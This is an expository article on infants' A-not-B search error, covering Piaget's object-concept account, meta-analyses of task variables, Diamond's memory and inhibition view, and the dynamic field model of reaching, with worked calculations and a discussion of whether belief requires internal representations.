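# Infant search errors and whether belief requires internal representations

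## The hiding task and the question it raises about belief

The A-not-B error is a mistake that infants of about 8 to 12 months make when they search for a hidden toy. An infant who has found a toy several times at one place, A, watches an experimenter hide it at a second place, B, and then reaches to A again. Jean Piaget, the Swiss psychologist who devised the task, took the error as a sign that infants of this age have only an incomplete concept of an object. Later psychologists have blamed weak memory, weak self-control, reaching habits and the experimenter's behaviour. The error is also a simple case of someone's actions not matching what she seems to know, and such cases make it hard for philosophers of mind to say what believing something consists in.

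### One session

Esther Thelen, Linda Smith and their colleagues developed one of the main explanations of the error. Their sessions were set up roughly as follows. An infant sits across a table from an experimenter. Between them is a brown box with two wells in its top, each covered by a brown lid. The lids are identical and their centres are only 12.5 cm apart, so they differ in little except that one is on the left and the other on the right.

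The experimenter begins with four training trials at A to get the infant used to reaching there, then runs six more trials at A. *Habituation and Dishabituation in Motor Behavior* (2022) describes such a trial. The infant watches the toy go into the well, and the experimenter waits a moment before pushing the box within reach. The infant reaches and usually gets the toy, then the experimenter gently takes it back and withdraws the box. The wait is 3 seconds for 8-month-olds and 5 seconds for 10-month-olds, because older infants still search correctly after delays that lead younger ones to make errors.

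The experimenter then puts the same toy into the well at B while the infant watches, covers it and waits the same 3 or 5 seconds. When the experimenter pushes the box forward, the infant reaches to A.

On this first B trial, 70 to 80% of infants go back to A. Infants who chose at random would be wrong half the time, so an error rate well above 50% suggests that they are drawn to the old place rather than merely confused. Dunn and Bremner (2019), in *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, found the same pattern in a slightly different set-up, with black cloths over wells 18 cm apart, five A trials and a 5-second delay. Of the 16 nine-month-olds in their standard condition, 15 searched correctly on the last A trial and 13 searched wrongly on the first B trial. Random choice would produce 13 or more errors out of 16 about 1% of the time. The infants also tended to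 repeat the error when the experimenter hid the toy at B again, making an average of 2.75 errors on the B trials, compared with 0.38 on the A trials.

Infants grow out of the search error. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* (Ramos, Pereira and Baptista, 2026) tabulates one study that followed infants over time. At 7 months, 2.8% of them reached correctly after the switch, rising to 45.6% at 10 months and 86.4% at 14 months.

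This session is less standard than the word "canonical" suggests. *Looking closely at infants' performance and experimental procedures in the A-not-B task*, a 2001 reply to Thelen and her colleagues by Adele Diamond, a psychologist with a rival explanation of the error, describes how it differs from most A-not-B studies. In most studies, according to Diamond, the covers stand out from the background and lie 28 to 30 cm apart. Infants typically get one or two trials at A, rather than six after a round of training. The experimenter moves to B only once the infant has reached correctly, whereas Thelen's group switched after a fixed number of trials. Diamond objected that nobody can measure perseveration (repeating an earlier response after the situation has changed) in an infant who never settled on a response. She also noted that in many of the Thelen group's sessions the experimenter hid no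 toy, and the infant reached for a visible lid.

These differences matter more for explaining the error than for establishing that it occurs. Diamond wrote that almost every laboratory finds it, whether the toy goes under a cup, under a cloth, behind a screen or into a well. But the differences do rule out close comparison of error rates between laboratories. Ramos and colleagues looked at 56 versions of the task that researchers have used to test self-control and memory in children up to 24 months. The delay was fixed in 28 versions and depended on how the child was doing in 21, while the other 7 had no delay.

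### Three readings of the wrong reach

Why does the infant reach to A when she saw the toy go into B a few seconds ago and shows every sign of wanting it?

Perhaps she believes that the toy is at A. Dunn and Bremner favour a similar view. They counted how often infants looked up at the experimenter after each search, assuming that infants look up when something violates their expectations. On the B trials of the standard condition, infants looked up an average of 1.45 times per trial after a wrong reach and never after a correct one. Dunn and Bremner conclude that the infants expected to find the toy where they had reached. The evidence does not establish this, because an infant who knew that the toy was at B, but whose hand went to A anyway, would also uncover an empty well and might also look up.

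Perhaps, then, she believes that the toy is at B but fails to act on that belief. In *Why do infants make A not B errors in a search task* (1998), Ahmed and Ruffman gave infants of 8 to 12 months a version of the task in which they only watched. The experimenter hid a toy at A, moved it to B and, after a delay, took it out of A or B. Infants looked longer when it came out of A, where it could not have been. Ahmed and Ruffman took this to show that the infants had some memory of where the toy was and expected it to turn up there.

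Diamond holds that infants "sometimes" know the right place even as they reach to the wrong one, and she complained that Thelen and her colleagues left out the "sometimes" when they quoted her. She compares the error to dialling a friend's old phone number after it has changed. You may have forgotten the change, or you may remind yourself of the new number as you walk to the phone and still dial the old one. Someone who saw only the dialling could not tell which had happened, and a psychologist who sees only an infant's reach is in much the same position.

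It is also possible that the infant has no belief about where the toy is. She may have had one and lost it during the delay, or it may be a mistake to explain her reach by a belief at all. Thelen and her colleagues lean toward this last view and reject the division between what an infant knows and what she can show she knows.

### Belief, representation and disposition

Choosing between these readings requires some agreement on what "belief" means. Philosophers use the word more broadly than most people do in conversation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines believing something as, roughly, taking it to be the case. In this sense, the word doesn't imply doubt or long reflection. A person believes that she has a head and that there is a coffee mug on her desk, and she still believes both when she is thinking about something else.

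According to *Belief* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a belief also typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy her desires if the belief were true, and she relies on it when she reasons. Someone who believes that it is raining takes an umbrella, and she may also work out that the washing on the line is getting wet. If we judged by action alone, we would say the infant believes that the toy is at A, since reaching there would get her the toy only if it were there. But she seems to believe that it is at B if we go by what surprises her when she only watches. In adults these signs mostly agree, so people seldom have to choose between them when deciding what someone believes.

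A *representation* is an internal state that stands for something, is used because it stands for that thing, and can be wrong about it. For example, a driver's memory of where she parked stands for the car's position, she relies on it to walk back, and it is wrong if someone has towed the car. Soreness in a runner's legs is not a representation of her run. The run caused it, and a doctor could infer the run from it, but nothing in the runner uses it to keep track of how far she went.

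A representation is *explicit* if it is a distinct internal state with a particular content that other processes can read and use. Someone who remembers the four digits of her bank code can type them, say them aloud, write them down or notice that they match her year of birth. Another person can produce the code only by letting her fingers run over the keypad. She has retained something, since she gets the money, but her other mental processes cannot use the digits. It is disputed whether her finger habit represents the code at all, and much the same dispute arises over the infant's reach.

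A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act, feel or think in a certain way in certain circumstances. A woman who is afraid of dogs is disposed to cross the road when she sees one, to feel her heart race and to expect a bite, and she has these tendencies even on a day when she meets no dog. When we ascribe a disposition to someone, we say what would happen under certain conditions but leave open what inside the person makes it happen. Similarly, a wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, though they break when dropped for quite different physical reasons.

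### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about the error often slide between three questions:

1. What causes infants to reach to A?
2. Do infants of this age represent hidden objects?
3. Does believing something require having an internal representation of it?

The first two are for experimenters. The last concerns belief as such, in adults, animals or machines as much as in infants.

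Piaget attributed the error to an incomplete object concept. Diamond attributes it to weak working memory (the ability to hold a recent fact in mind) combined with weak inhibition (the ability to hold back a habitual act). Thelen, Smith and their colleagues hold that the memory of past reaches biases the plan for the next reach towards A. József Topál and his colleagues, whose 2008 experiment Dunn and Bremner discuss, hold that the experimenter's eye contact and friendly talk mislead infants into treating A as the place to search.

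Researchers who measure looking, such as Renée Baillargeon, say that infants represent hidden objects well before 8 months. Piaget thought that infants' grasp of hidden objects was still limited at the age when they make the A-not-B error. Thelen and Smith think that knowing where the toy is takes shape as the infant looks, remembers and reaches, rather than being stored knowledge that the infant either uses or ignores when reaching. Psychologists still make similar arguments. *Cognitive understanding is a functional coordination pattern, just like swimming* (2025) uses the A-not-B error to argue that understanding depends on circumstances, just as a skilled swimmer can fail in heavy clothes or a storm.

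The main positions on belief are representationalism, dispositionalism and interpretivism. In a passage that Downes quotes, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel defines the first two while arguing for dispositionalism. A representationalist says a person believes something when a representation with the right content plays the right causal role in her thinking; Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum defend this view. A dispositionalist says she believes it when she has the right pattern of dispositions to act, feel and think, whatever produces them. An interpretivist says she believes it when the best overall interpretation of her behaviour includes that belief.

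Answering one of the three questions leaves the others open. For example, memory of past reaches might fully explain the error. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, support this view with the strong point that infants commit the error even when nothing is hidden, and a faulty idea of hidden objects can hardly be to blame then. But this view concerns only the cause of the reach. The same infants might represent hidden objects perfectly well and still reach to A out of habit, just as Diamond's caller knows the new number but dials the old one. Ruffman (2001), in *Understanding A-not-B errors as a function of object representation*, grants that infants may perseverate without any object but still argues, from tasks in which they do not search, that the A-not-B task is about how they represent objects.

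The reverse inference also fails. Even if infants do represent the toy at B, that doesn't explain why they reach for A. Possible explanations include poor inhibition, the memory of past reaches, and misleading cues from the experimenter.

Neither experimental result would decide what belief is, because a representationalist and a dispositionalist could agree on every measurement made of infants and still disagree about what an infant believes. Suppose an infant has an accurate representation of the toy at B. A representationalist will ask whether it plays the right role in her thinking, given that it does not guide her reaching. A dispositionalist can accept that the representation exists and still ask whether she is disposed, across enough situations, to act and react as someone would who took the toy to be at B. If she has no such representation, the representationalist must deny that she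 believes the toy is at B, while the dispositionalist still has to look at the whole pattern of what she does.

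## Piaget's explanation by an incomplete object concept

The object concept, or object permanence, is the understanding that an object continues to exist, in a definite place, when it is out of sight. In *The Construction of Reality in the Child*, Piaget (1954) argued that infants are not born with this understanding and cannot get it from perception alone. They build it in six stages over about the first year and a half, and they make the A-not-B error in Stage IV. In a note on the French original, *La construction du réel chez l'enfant*, the Centre Jean Piaget (2024) describes his evidence as observations that he and his wife Valentine made of their own children.

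### Before, during and after Stage IV

When Piaget's infant daughters seemed to remember an absent person, he thought they were only continuing or repeating an act of looking, without believing that the person still existed out of sight. At not quite three months, Jacqueline watched her mother leave and kept looking in the same direction until she came back. At nearly five months, Lucienne kept turning from the breast to the spot where she had seen her father, and looked disappointed when he had gone. Piaget argued that even recognising an object requires no mental image of it. The infant only has to return to a way of acting that she has used on it before, which he called a schema.

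Piaget took the same view of Stage III, which lasts from about 4 to 9 months. According to *Object permanence in five month old infants*, infants of this age who lose sight of a moving object look for it further along its path. If they drop something and it falls out of sight, they stretch out an arm to get it back. In both cases they are continuing a movement they had already begun, and they do not yet search systematically for things that have vanished.

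In Stage IV the infant will pull a cloth off a toy she can no longer see, but she takes no account of where the toy has moved since she last found it. Bjork and Cummings, in *Infant search errors* (1984), quote Piaget as saying that the toy remains "at disposal in the place where the action has made use of it". Piaget later gave the example of an 11-month-old boy who had got his ball back from under an armchair. A moment later the ball rolled under a low sofa, and when the boy couldn't find it there, he went back to the armchair. Piaget thought that a child at this stage believes an action that has succeeded once must succeed again. But the boy tried the sofa first, so he had noticed where the ball went. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, which Bjork and Cummings attribute to Piaget's theory, that a Stage IV infant never registers the new hiding place.

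From about 12 months, in Stage V, children can follow an object through moves that they see, but not through moves that they don't see. If an experimenter hides a toy in a box, slides the box under a cover, tips the toy out there and brings the box back empty, the child will search only in the box, according to Lancaster University's *Search errors in infancy*. Children stop making this error in Stage VI, at 16 to 18 months, when they can form an image of an absent object and its movements.

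A Stage IV infant already expects that she can get a vanished toy back, but she does not understand that the toy has a position of its own, which changes when somebody moves it and does not depend on where she last found it. In Piaget's terms, she has not yet separated the object from her action, or placed it among spatial and causal relations that hold whatever she does.

A missing mental image of the toy can't be Piaget's explanation of the error, because he thought that children form such images only in Stage VI, months after they stop making the simple A-not-B error in Stage V. He thought that knowledge at this age consists in ways of acting, which puts him closer to Thelen and Smith than one might expect. Unlike them, he treated the wrong reach as evidence of how infants understand objects.

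### What should happen if Piaget is right

If an infant links the toy to A because of her own success there, her activity at A should be critical to the error. W. F. Evans examined this claim in a dissertation, *The Stage IV error in Piaget's theory of object concept development*, and concluded that activity at A is not critical.

Piaget's explanation also predicts that infants who search in the wrong place will go back to A in particular. This can't be tested with two wells, because every wrong reach is then a reach to A. Bjork and Cummings therefore cut a row of five holes in a block of foam rubber and tested 36 infants, most of them 8 or 9 months old. They hid a toy twice in the hole at one end (A), then hid it in the hole at the other end (B) and made the infant wait 3 seconds. On this first B trial, 18 infants searched correctly. Of the 18 who did not, 8 chose the hole next to B, 7 chose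 the next one along, and only 1 went back to A. Cummings and Bjork had found much the same in *The Search Behavior of 12 to 14 Month-Old Infants* (1981), which tested older infants with moves they could not see. Piaget's account of Stage V also implies returns to A in that case.

Bjork and Cummings concluded that infants remember roughly where the toy is and that A means nothing special to them. I think the evidence supports only the first conclusion.

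B was at the end of the row, so every mistake lay on A's side of it. An infant with a slightly imprecise memory of B and an infant drawn partway towards A would have chosen the same hole. Diamond and her colleagues later used seven wells in a row, with A at the second and B at the fifth. Marcovitch and Zelazo (1999), in *The A-Not-B Error*, report that 36% of searches in that experiment went to the two wells between A and B, and 15% to the two wells beyond B. Imprecise memory alone should have produced about as many mistakes on each side. So infants were drawn towards A to some extent, but most infants in these experiments did not behave as if the toy were still at A.

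The effect of delay is a bigger problem for Piaget's explanation. An infant who doesn't grasp that the toy has moved should be just as likely to err without a wait as with one. But Dunn and Bremner describe an experiment by Paul Harris in which 10-month-olds made more errors after a 5-second wait than after none. In *Comparison of human infants and rhesus monkeys on Piaget's AB task*, Diamond and Goldman-Rakic found that a wait of 2 to 5 seconds was enough to cause errors at 7.5 to 9 months, and that the necessary wait increased with age after that.

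Piaget's account can partly explain the effect of delay, although Dunn and Bremner say it cannot. Piaget already held that younger infants can continue an action once they have begun it, so an infant allowed to reach at once could follow her own gaze to B without understanding anything about where the toy is. It is harder to see why the delay she can cope with should lengthen month by month, which a steadily improving memory would explain.

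Poor memory can also produce a very similar error in people who presumably understand objects well. Schacter, Moscovitch and colleagues (1986), in *Mnemonic Precedence in Amnesic Patients*, found that amnesic patients could retrieve an object from its first hiding place after a brief delay, but searched there again after it was hidden somewhere new. Infants may err for a different reason, but the error alone does not prove that their object concept is defective.

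### Two attempts to pool the experiments

Laboratories ran the task in so many ways that single experiments could not settle which differences matter. In 1986, Wellman, Cross and Bartsch tried to settle this with a meta-analysis, a statistical analysis of many studies together. Their main analysis covered 30 studies and 58 conditions, where a condition is one group of infants tested in one way. Marcovitch and Zelazo dropped 11 of these conditions because they departed too far from the standard task, and added 60 others, for a total of 107. Both teams asked what predicts where infants search on the first B trial.

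| Factor | Wellman, Cross and Bartsch | Marcovitch and Zelazo |
|---|---|---|
| Greater age | More correct searches | More correct searches |
| Longer delay | Fewer correct searches | Fewer correct searches |
| More trials at A | No effect | Fewer correct searches |
| More hiding places | More correct searches, fewer returns to A | Fewer returns to A, but no more correct searches |
| Hiding places further apart | No effect | More correct searches |
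| Distinctive covers or backgrounds | More correct searches | No reliable effect |

Marcovitch and Zelazo's preferred equation for the proportion of infants who search correctly is

$$P(\text{correct}) = L(-1.25 + 0.21\,\text{age} - 0.25\,\text{delay} - 0.17\,\text{A trials} + 0.02\,\text{distance})$$

where $L(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ keeps the answer between 0 and 1. With age in months and delay in seconds, each extra second of waiting cuts the odds of a correct search by about 22%, and each extra A trial cuts them by about 16%. An extra month of age raises the odds by about 23%, roughly enough to offset one more second of delay.

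The disagreement over A trials matters because a habit should get stronger with practice. Piaget's theory gives no clear reason to expect this, since he thought a single success could be enough to link the toy to A. Marcovitch and Zelazo attribute the earlier null result to the fact that few experimenters had used many A trials. Infants had three or fewer in 41 of the 58 original conditions, so an effect would have been hard to detect. They also cite a 1971 experiment by Landers, in which 71% of infants erred after two A trials and 86% after eight or ten. The infants with more practice also kept making the error for longer.

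This explanation is incomplete. In the larger data set, 90 of the 107 conditions had three or fewer A trials, so 17 had more, the same number as before. The new statistical method does not explain the difference either, because Marcovitch and Zelazo found no effect of A trials when they applied it to the original 58 conditions. The result seems to depend on which conditions are pooled.

Uncounted training reaches make the pooled figures even harder to interpret. Bjork and Cummings gave infants two A trials after a warm-up in which the infants twice retrieved a partly covered toy from A. The Thelen group gave four training trials at A before its six A trials. If an analyst counts only the official A trials, infants with different amounts of practice can be counted as having had the same amount, and a real effect of practice will look weaker than it is.

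Errors may also not increase steadily with the number of A trials. Marcovitch and Zelazo (2006), in *The Influence of Number of A Trials on 2-Year-Olds' Behavior*, describe an experiment they ran with Schmuckler in which 9-month-olds erred more often after six A trials than after one or eleven. A regression that tests for a steady rise or fall would partly miss such a pattern. Practice at A probably matters, at least over the first several trials, but the meta-analyses are not the best evidence for it.

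### Can a concept come and go with the covers?

Wellman, Cross and Bartsch found that, at each age, infants reliably made the error of searching at A with one combination of delay and number of hiding places, and reliably searched correctly at B with another. Other researchers have reported fewer errors when there are landmarks near the hiding places, or when infants do the task at home. In Marcovitch and Zelazo's analysis, infants also did better when the hiding places were further apart.

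These findings prompt an objection to Piaget. If an infant does not understand that the toy has moved, placing the wells farther apart or changing the covers cannot give her the concept she lacks.

Some of the evidence for this objection is weaker than it looks. When a change to the task lowers the error rate from 80% to about 50%, infants may be searching better, or the change may have distracted them into choosing at random. Dunn and Bremner point out that repeated B trials can help distinguish these possibilities. George Butterworth found that a group whose searches looked random on the first B trial included some infants who kept searching correctly and others who kept searching wrongly. The reliably correct searches that Wellman, Cross and Bartsch found don't have this problem, because guessing would not have beaten chance.

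The objection also assumes that an infant who has a concept will always be able to use it. A child who understands subtraction may get 9 − 4 right and still get 9,003 − 478 wrong. A defender of Piaget can similarly say that infants' object concept is new and fragile, so they can use it to guide their search when the wait is short and the places are easy to tell apart, but not when the task is harder.

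This reply saves Piaget's theory by changing its original claim that Stage IV infants lack a particular piece of understanding. The defender now says that they have it in a weak form. If she also judges how demanding a task was by whether infants failed it, no result can count against her, because she can credit every correct search to the concept and blame every error on the task's difficulty. To make the reply testable, she would have to say in advance which tasks are easy, using some measure other than infants' success at searching.

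One fairly clear case is a toy that stays in full view at B. The infant has nothing to remember and needs no understanding of hidden objects, so even a fragile concept should be enough. Yet Bremner and Knowles found, in an experiment that Dunn and Bremner cite, that infants still sometimes reach to A. Infants can also make the error when the experimenter hides no toy at all. A defender of Piaget's explanation could reply that the task is still demanding because the infant has to resist a practised reach, but then that difficulty explains the error and an incomplete object concept adds nothing.

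## The dynamic field model of reaching

In 2001, Esther Thelen, Gregor Schöner, Christian Scheier and Linda Smith published a mathematical model of infants' tendency to repeat a practised reach. The model describes how plans to reach in different directions grow, fade and compete during the few seconds of a trial, and how each reach leaves a trace that affects the next one. The equations contain no term for an object or for what the infant thinks about one.

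### Why the model uses a field

The model comes from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of systems whose present state determines how they will change. One of its main ideas is the attractor, a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Schöner (2008), in *Dynamical Systems Approaches to Cognition*, explains attractors using the housefly, which chases other flies as part of mating. The fly's flight motor turns it toward movement on either side. The turning force is zero when the moving target is straight ahead, so flying straight at the target is an attractor. If there are two targets close together, the fly heads between them, but if they are far apart, it flies at one or the other, depending on chance and the direction it was already heading.

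An infant facing two lids also has to end up reaching for one or the other, but a single number, like the fly's heading, can't describe her state. The fly always has a heading, whereas an infant may have no plan to reach, or may be partly prepared to reach in two directions at once. Schöner makes the same point about rhythmic movements. We can describe two moving fingers by how far one is ahead of the other in its cycle, but that quantity has no obvious value once the fingers stop.

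Thelen and her colleagues therefore used a dynamic field, a continuous range of possible movements, each with a level of activation that changes over time. Here $x$ is the direction of a reach, from the far left of the box to the far right, and $u(x,t)$ is how strongly the infant is prepared to reach in direction $x$ at time $t$. You can picture the field as a curve above the box. If the infant is preparing to reach to A, the curve has a bump over A, called an activation peak. When the experimenter pushes the box forward, the simulated reach goes wherever the curve is highest.

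### What pushes the curve up

Spencer, Smith and Thelen (2001), in *Tests of a Dynamic Systems Account of the A-not-B Error*, describe three inputs to the field. The task input comes from the layout of the box and stays the same throughout the session. It consists of two bumps, one for each lid, which are small because the lids are usually the same dull colour as the box and do little to attract a reach.

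The cue, called the specific input in the model, comes from the experimenter waving or tapping the toy and putting it into a well. It is strong, but it lasts only as long as the hiding and is zero during the delay.

The memory input comes from the infant's earlier reaches. After she has reached to A once, the next trial starts with a little extra activation at A, before the experimenter has done anything. Further reaches to A add to this activation.

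The total input, $S(x,t)$, is the sum of these three. The field then changes according to this equation:

$$\tau\,\frac{\partial u(x,t)}{\partial t} = -u(x,t) + S(x,t) + \int w(x-x')\,f(u(x',t))\,dx' + h + \text{noise}$$

The left side is the rate at which activation in direction $x$ changes, multiplied by a time constant, $\tau$. A larger $\tau$ makes the field respond more slowly. Thelen and her colleagues set $\tau$ to 500 milliseconds.

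On the right side, $-u$ makes activation fade, and $h$ is the resting level, where the field settles when nothing is acting on it. If we ignore the integral and the noise, activation in each direction moves towards $h + S$, covering about 63% of the remaining distance every half second. So a cue raises activation within a second or so, and activation falls back just as fast when the cue ends.

The integral describes how directions affect one another. It adds up the influence on $x$ of every other direction, $x'$. How much influence $x'$ has depends on how active it is, through the function $f$, and on how far it is from $x$, through the function $w$. Models of this kind usually give $f$ and $w$ the following forms:

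$$f(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta u}} \qquad\qquad w(x-x') = w_e\,e^{-(x-x')^2/2\sigma^2} - w_i$$

The function $f$ is a soft threshold, or sigmoid. It is close to 0 when activation is well below zero, exactly one half at zero, and close to 1 when activation is well above zero. Directions with activation far below the threshold therefore have almost no effect on the others. $\beta$ sets how sharply $f$ changes around the threshold.

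The function $w$ is the interaction kernel. Its first part is positive and shrinks with distance, so active directions raise the activation of their neighbours over a range set by $\sigma$. The second part, $w_i$, lowers activation by the same amount at every distance. Together, they raise activation near an active direction and lower it further away. A group of neighbouring active directions therefore strengthens its own activation and suppresses the rest of the field.

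Finally, the noise term adds small random changes, so the same settings can lead to a reach to A in one run and to B in the next.

The memory trace needs a separate, slower equation. Modellers write it in several ways, and a simple one is

$$\tau_m\,\frac{\partial m(x,t)}{\partial t} = -m(x,t) + r(x,t)$$

Here $m$ is the level of the trace, which runs from 0 to 1, and $r$ is a bump over the direction of the infant's reach. The equation applies while she reaches, and the trace keeps its level between reaches. The time constant $\tau_m$ is much longer than $\tau$, so a single reach changes the trace only slightly. If each reach to A closed 11% of the gap between the trace's level at A and 1, six reaches would raise that level from 0 to about 0.5. With the four training trials that Thelen's group gave before the six A trials, there would be ten reaches, and the level would be about 0.69.

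How strongly the infant is prepared to reach may also matter. Spencer and colleagues argue that a shorter delay on the A trials keeps the field more active at A when the child reaches, which leaves a stronger trace. When they tested two-year-olds, they therefore used a delay of 3 seconds on the A trials and 10 seconds on the B trials.

### A B trial worked by hand

In the published simulations, the cue has a strength of 4 and the memory input a strength of 3, so the trace adds $3m$ to activation at A. We can use these numbers to work out roughly what happens on the first B trial. The calculation below is an illustration, not a result from the 2001 paper. It leaves out noise and interactions between directions, holds the memory input constant, and assumes that the infant has no trace at B.

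Suppose the hiding lasts long enough for the cue to have its full effect. When the hiding ends, activation is 4 at B and $3m$ at A, measured from the level set by $h$ and the task input. That level is the same for both places, so it doesn't affect which has the higher activation. The cue's effect at B then fades as $4e^{-t/0.5}$, with $t$ in seconds, while the pull towards A stays constant.

For an infant whose trace is halfway to its maximum ($m = 0.5$), the trial goes like this:

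| Seconds since the hiding ended | Left of the cue at B | Pull of the trace at A | Place in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.25 | 2.43 | 1.50 | B |
| 0.49 | 1.50 | 1.50 | Neither |
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.50 | A |
| 3 | 0.01 | 1.50 | A |

In general, the lead passes to A when $4e^{-t/0.5} = 3m$, which gives

$$t = 0.5\,\ln\frac{4}{3m}$$

A full trace ($m = 1$) becomes stronger than the cue after about 0.14 seconds, and a trace of only 0.1 does so after about 1.3 seconds. At the moment of hiding, even a full trace is weaker than the cue (3 versus 4), so an infant who could reach at once would go to B. The model therefore explains why a delay matters, which was hard to explain on Piaget's account.

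But in this calculation, the delay stops mattering too soon. Almost nothing is left of the cue after 3 seconds, so infants should search hardly any worse after 8 seconds than after 3. In an experiment by Diamond and Doar that Spencer and colleagues cite, however, 10-month-olds searched better after 3 seconds than after 8, and 12-month-olds searched better after 8 seconds than after 12. Something must keep the plan to reach to B going for several seconds after the cue has ended, and in the full model the interactions between directions do this.

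### How a peak outlasts its cue

If the cue pushes activation at B above the threshold, the directions around B start to support one another, which raises activation further. If this support is strong enough, it keeps activation above the threshold even after the cue has gone, and modellers call the peak self-sustained. If activation never gets near the threshold, neighbouring directions give almost no support and the peak is input-driven, meaning that it fades within about half a second once the input ends.

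Perone and Simmering (2019) describe the same two states in *Connecting the Dots*, a review of later field models. In their models, a peak can survive the loss of its input when excitation between neighbours is strong, but it decays when that excitation is weak. It is disputed whether a peak that lasts in this way represents the toy's location.

Thelen and her colleagues switched their field from one state to the other by changing the resting level, $h$, which they set to −12 for younger infants and −6 for older ones. At −12, a cue of 4 and a full trace of 3 raise activation only to −5, still below the threshold, not counting the small task input. At −6, the same two inputs would raise it to 1.

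A second simplified calculation shows why this matters for the B trial. Treat A and B as single points and replace the soft threshold with a sharp one at zero. Say that the lids add 2.5 at each place, and that a place above the threshold gets 8 from its neighbours. These last two numbers are made up for the example. Activation at B then settles at these levels:

| Moment on the first B trial | Younger ($h = -12$) | Older ($h = -6$) |
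|---|---|---|
| Before the hiding | −9.5 | −3.5 |
| During the cue, without the neighbours | −5.5 | 0.5 |
| During the cue, with any support from the neighbours | −5.5 | 8.5 |
| After the cue has ended and its effect has faded | −9.5 | 4.5 |

In the older infant, the cue lifts B just over the threshold. The neighbours then add their 8, and activation stays at 4.5 after the cue has gone. In the younger infant, B never reaches the threshold, so it receives no support and falls back to its starting level.

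In both infants, a trace of 0.5 adds 1.5 at A. This brings the total at A to −8.0 in the younger infant, which is higher than the −9.5 at B, so she reaches to A. In the older infant the total at A is −2.0, which is lower than the 4.5 at B, so she reaches to B. In the full model, the older infant's peak at B would lower the total at A further through the negative part of the kernel.

Even if something pushed B above the threshold in the younger infant, the peak would not last. With support from its neighbours, B would settle at −12 + 2.5 + 8 = −1.5, which is below the threshold, and the support would then stop. A small rise in $h$ can therefore greatly change what the infant does. Schöner says this is typical of nonlinear systems, in which a gradual change in the underlying forces can produce a sudden change in behaviour.

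A setting between these two can give different results at A and B. With $h = -8$ and a trace of 0.6 at A, a cue at A brings activation there to −8 + 2.5 + 1.8 + 4 = 0.3, which is enough for the neighbours to sustain the peak through the delay. A cue at B brings activation only to −1.5, and it fades. The same infant could then maintain a peak for a hiding at A but not for one at B. Perone and Simmering show a similar effect with colours. In their model, the first showing of a red star produces a peak that disappears with the star. On the second showing, the trace left by the first helps the peak survive.

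### A simulated session

Thelen and her colleagues simulated a session of six A trials and two B trials 500 times, with different noise each time. They could then compare the proportion of simulated reaches to A on each trial with the proportion of infants who reach there. The difference between the two settings of $h$ is clearest on the first A trial (A1), the last A trial (A6) and the first B trial (B1).

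Suppose the infant has not reached to either place before A1. At the older setting, the hiding starts a peak at A that lasts through the delay, and the infant reaches to A. At the younger setting, the peak fades. With no trace to favour either side, the reach depends mostly on noise once the delay is a few seconds long. This helps to explain why experimenters begin with training trials, in which the infant reaches to A for a toy that is easy to get. These reaches leave a trace at A before the test starts.

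A chance reach to B during the A trials would add to the trace at B and weaken the one at A, so an infant who made several such reaches would be less likely to reach to A on the first B trial. Averaging over all infants would hide this effect, because each infant has a different history of reaches.

By A6 the trace at A is well established. At the older setting, the cue and the trace both favour A, and the peak is even more secure than before. At the younger setting, the infant now also reaches to A on most runs, but the cue's effect has still faded by the end of the delay, and the trace alone puts A ahead. She would probably have reached to A even if she had looked away while the experimenter hid the toy. If the model is right, a young infant's correct searches on the later A trials are poor evidence that she remembers where the toy went.

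On B1 the field starts with more activation at A, because of the trace. The experimenter hides the toy at B, and a peak grows there and overtakes A. Up to this point the field behaves the same way under both settings. During the delay the younger infant's peak at B decays until the activation at A is higher, and when the box comes forward she reaches to A. The older infant's peak at B survives, and she reaches to B.

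In the model, the reach on the first B trial also affects the second trial. An infant who reaches to A by mistake adds to her trace there, so she is likely to repeat the mistake, as Dunn and Bremner's nine-month-olds did. If she reaches correctly, she begins to build a trace at B, which makes the next correct reach easier.

The older infant's peak is self-sustained, but it can still end. In Perone and Simmering's account, noise can make a peak collapse, and another peak nearby can push it below the threshold. A longer delay gives noise more time to make the peak collapse, which may be why Diamond and Doar's 12-month-olds still did worse after 12 seconds than after 8. To explain an ability that improves month by month, however, the model would need $h$ to rise gradually rather than take only two values.

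### Habit without a separate brake

In the model, the younger infant's habit of reaching to A is just the memory trace. The trace has a strength and a location, and it adds to the activation at that location whenever the infant is preparing to reach. It is not a rule such as "when you see the box, reach to the left". An infant with a strong trace at A can still reach to B if the plan for B is stronger when she reaches.

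In the model, an infant can stop making the error without holding back the reach to A. An older infant has built up the same trace as a younger one, but her plan to reach to B is still strong at the end of the delay, so the trace is not enough to draw her reach to A. If the habit were a fixed response to the box, she might need some way to hold it back. Diamond, who blames the error partly on weak inhibition, thinks that she does.

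The word "inhibition" can cause confusion because the model contains another kind, in which active directions lower the activation of distant ones through the negative part of the kernel. This inhibition helps form every peak, at A as much as at B, and doesn't require the infant to notice that a reach is wrong. It has little effect at the younger setting, where activation stays too low for directions to influence one another much.

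The model shows that the error could appear and disappear without any change in the ability Diamond describes, which is holding back a practised reach. It does not show that infants lack this ability. Diamond's other factor, working memory, is harder to leave out, because a peak that maintains the plan for B after the hiding is over does much of what she attributes to working memory. The two explanations are therefore closer than the dispute suggests, and they differ most clearly on whether infants also need a separate way of holding back a practised reach.

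Spencer and colleagues say that the same processes guide reaches to remembered places at any age, so older children should make similar errors if the delay is long enough or they have had enough practice at A. They tested this by burying toys in a sandbox and having two-year-olds search for them.

### What the equation leaves unexplained

The most serious gap in the model is that nothing in its equations makes the resting level, $h$, rise as an infant gets older. Thelen and her colleagues chose the values −12 and −6 by hand. The model shows that a higher resting level would be enough to end the error, but not why the level should rise or whether it does. Brain growth or months of practice at reaching might raise it, and the model would fit equally well in either case.

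Later modellers explain the change with age differently. The model that Perone and Simmering review has one layer for taking in new items, another for keeping them in memory, and a shared layer of inhibition. To simulate the A-not-B task, the modellers give it weak constant inputs at the two wells and a brief strong input where the experimenter hides the toy. They strengthen the input at both wells when the experimenter pushes the box forward. On the first B trial, in the version that simulates younger infants, the memory trace at A makes the peak at B collapse during the delay, and a new peak forms at A.

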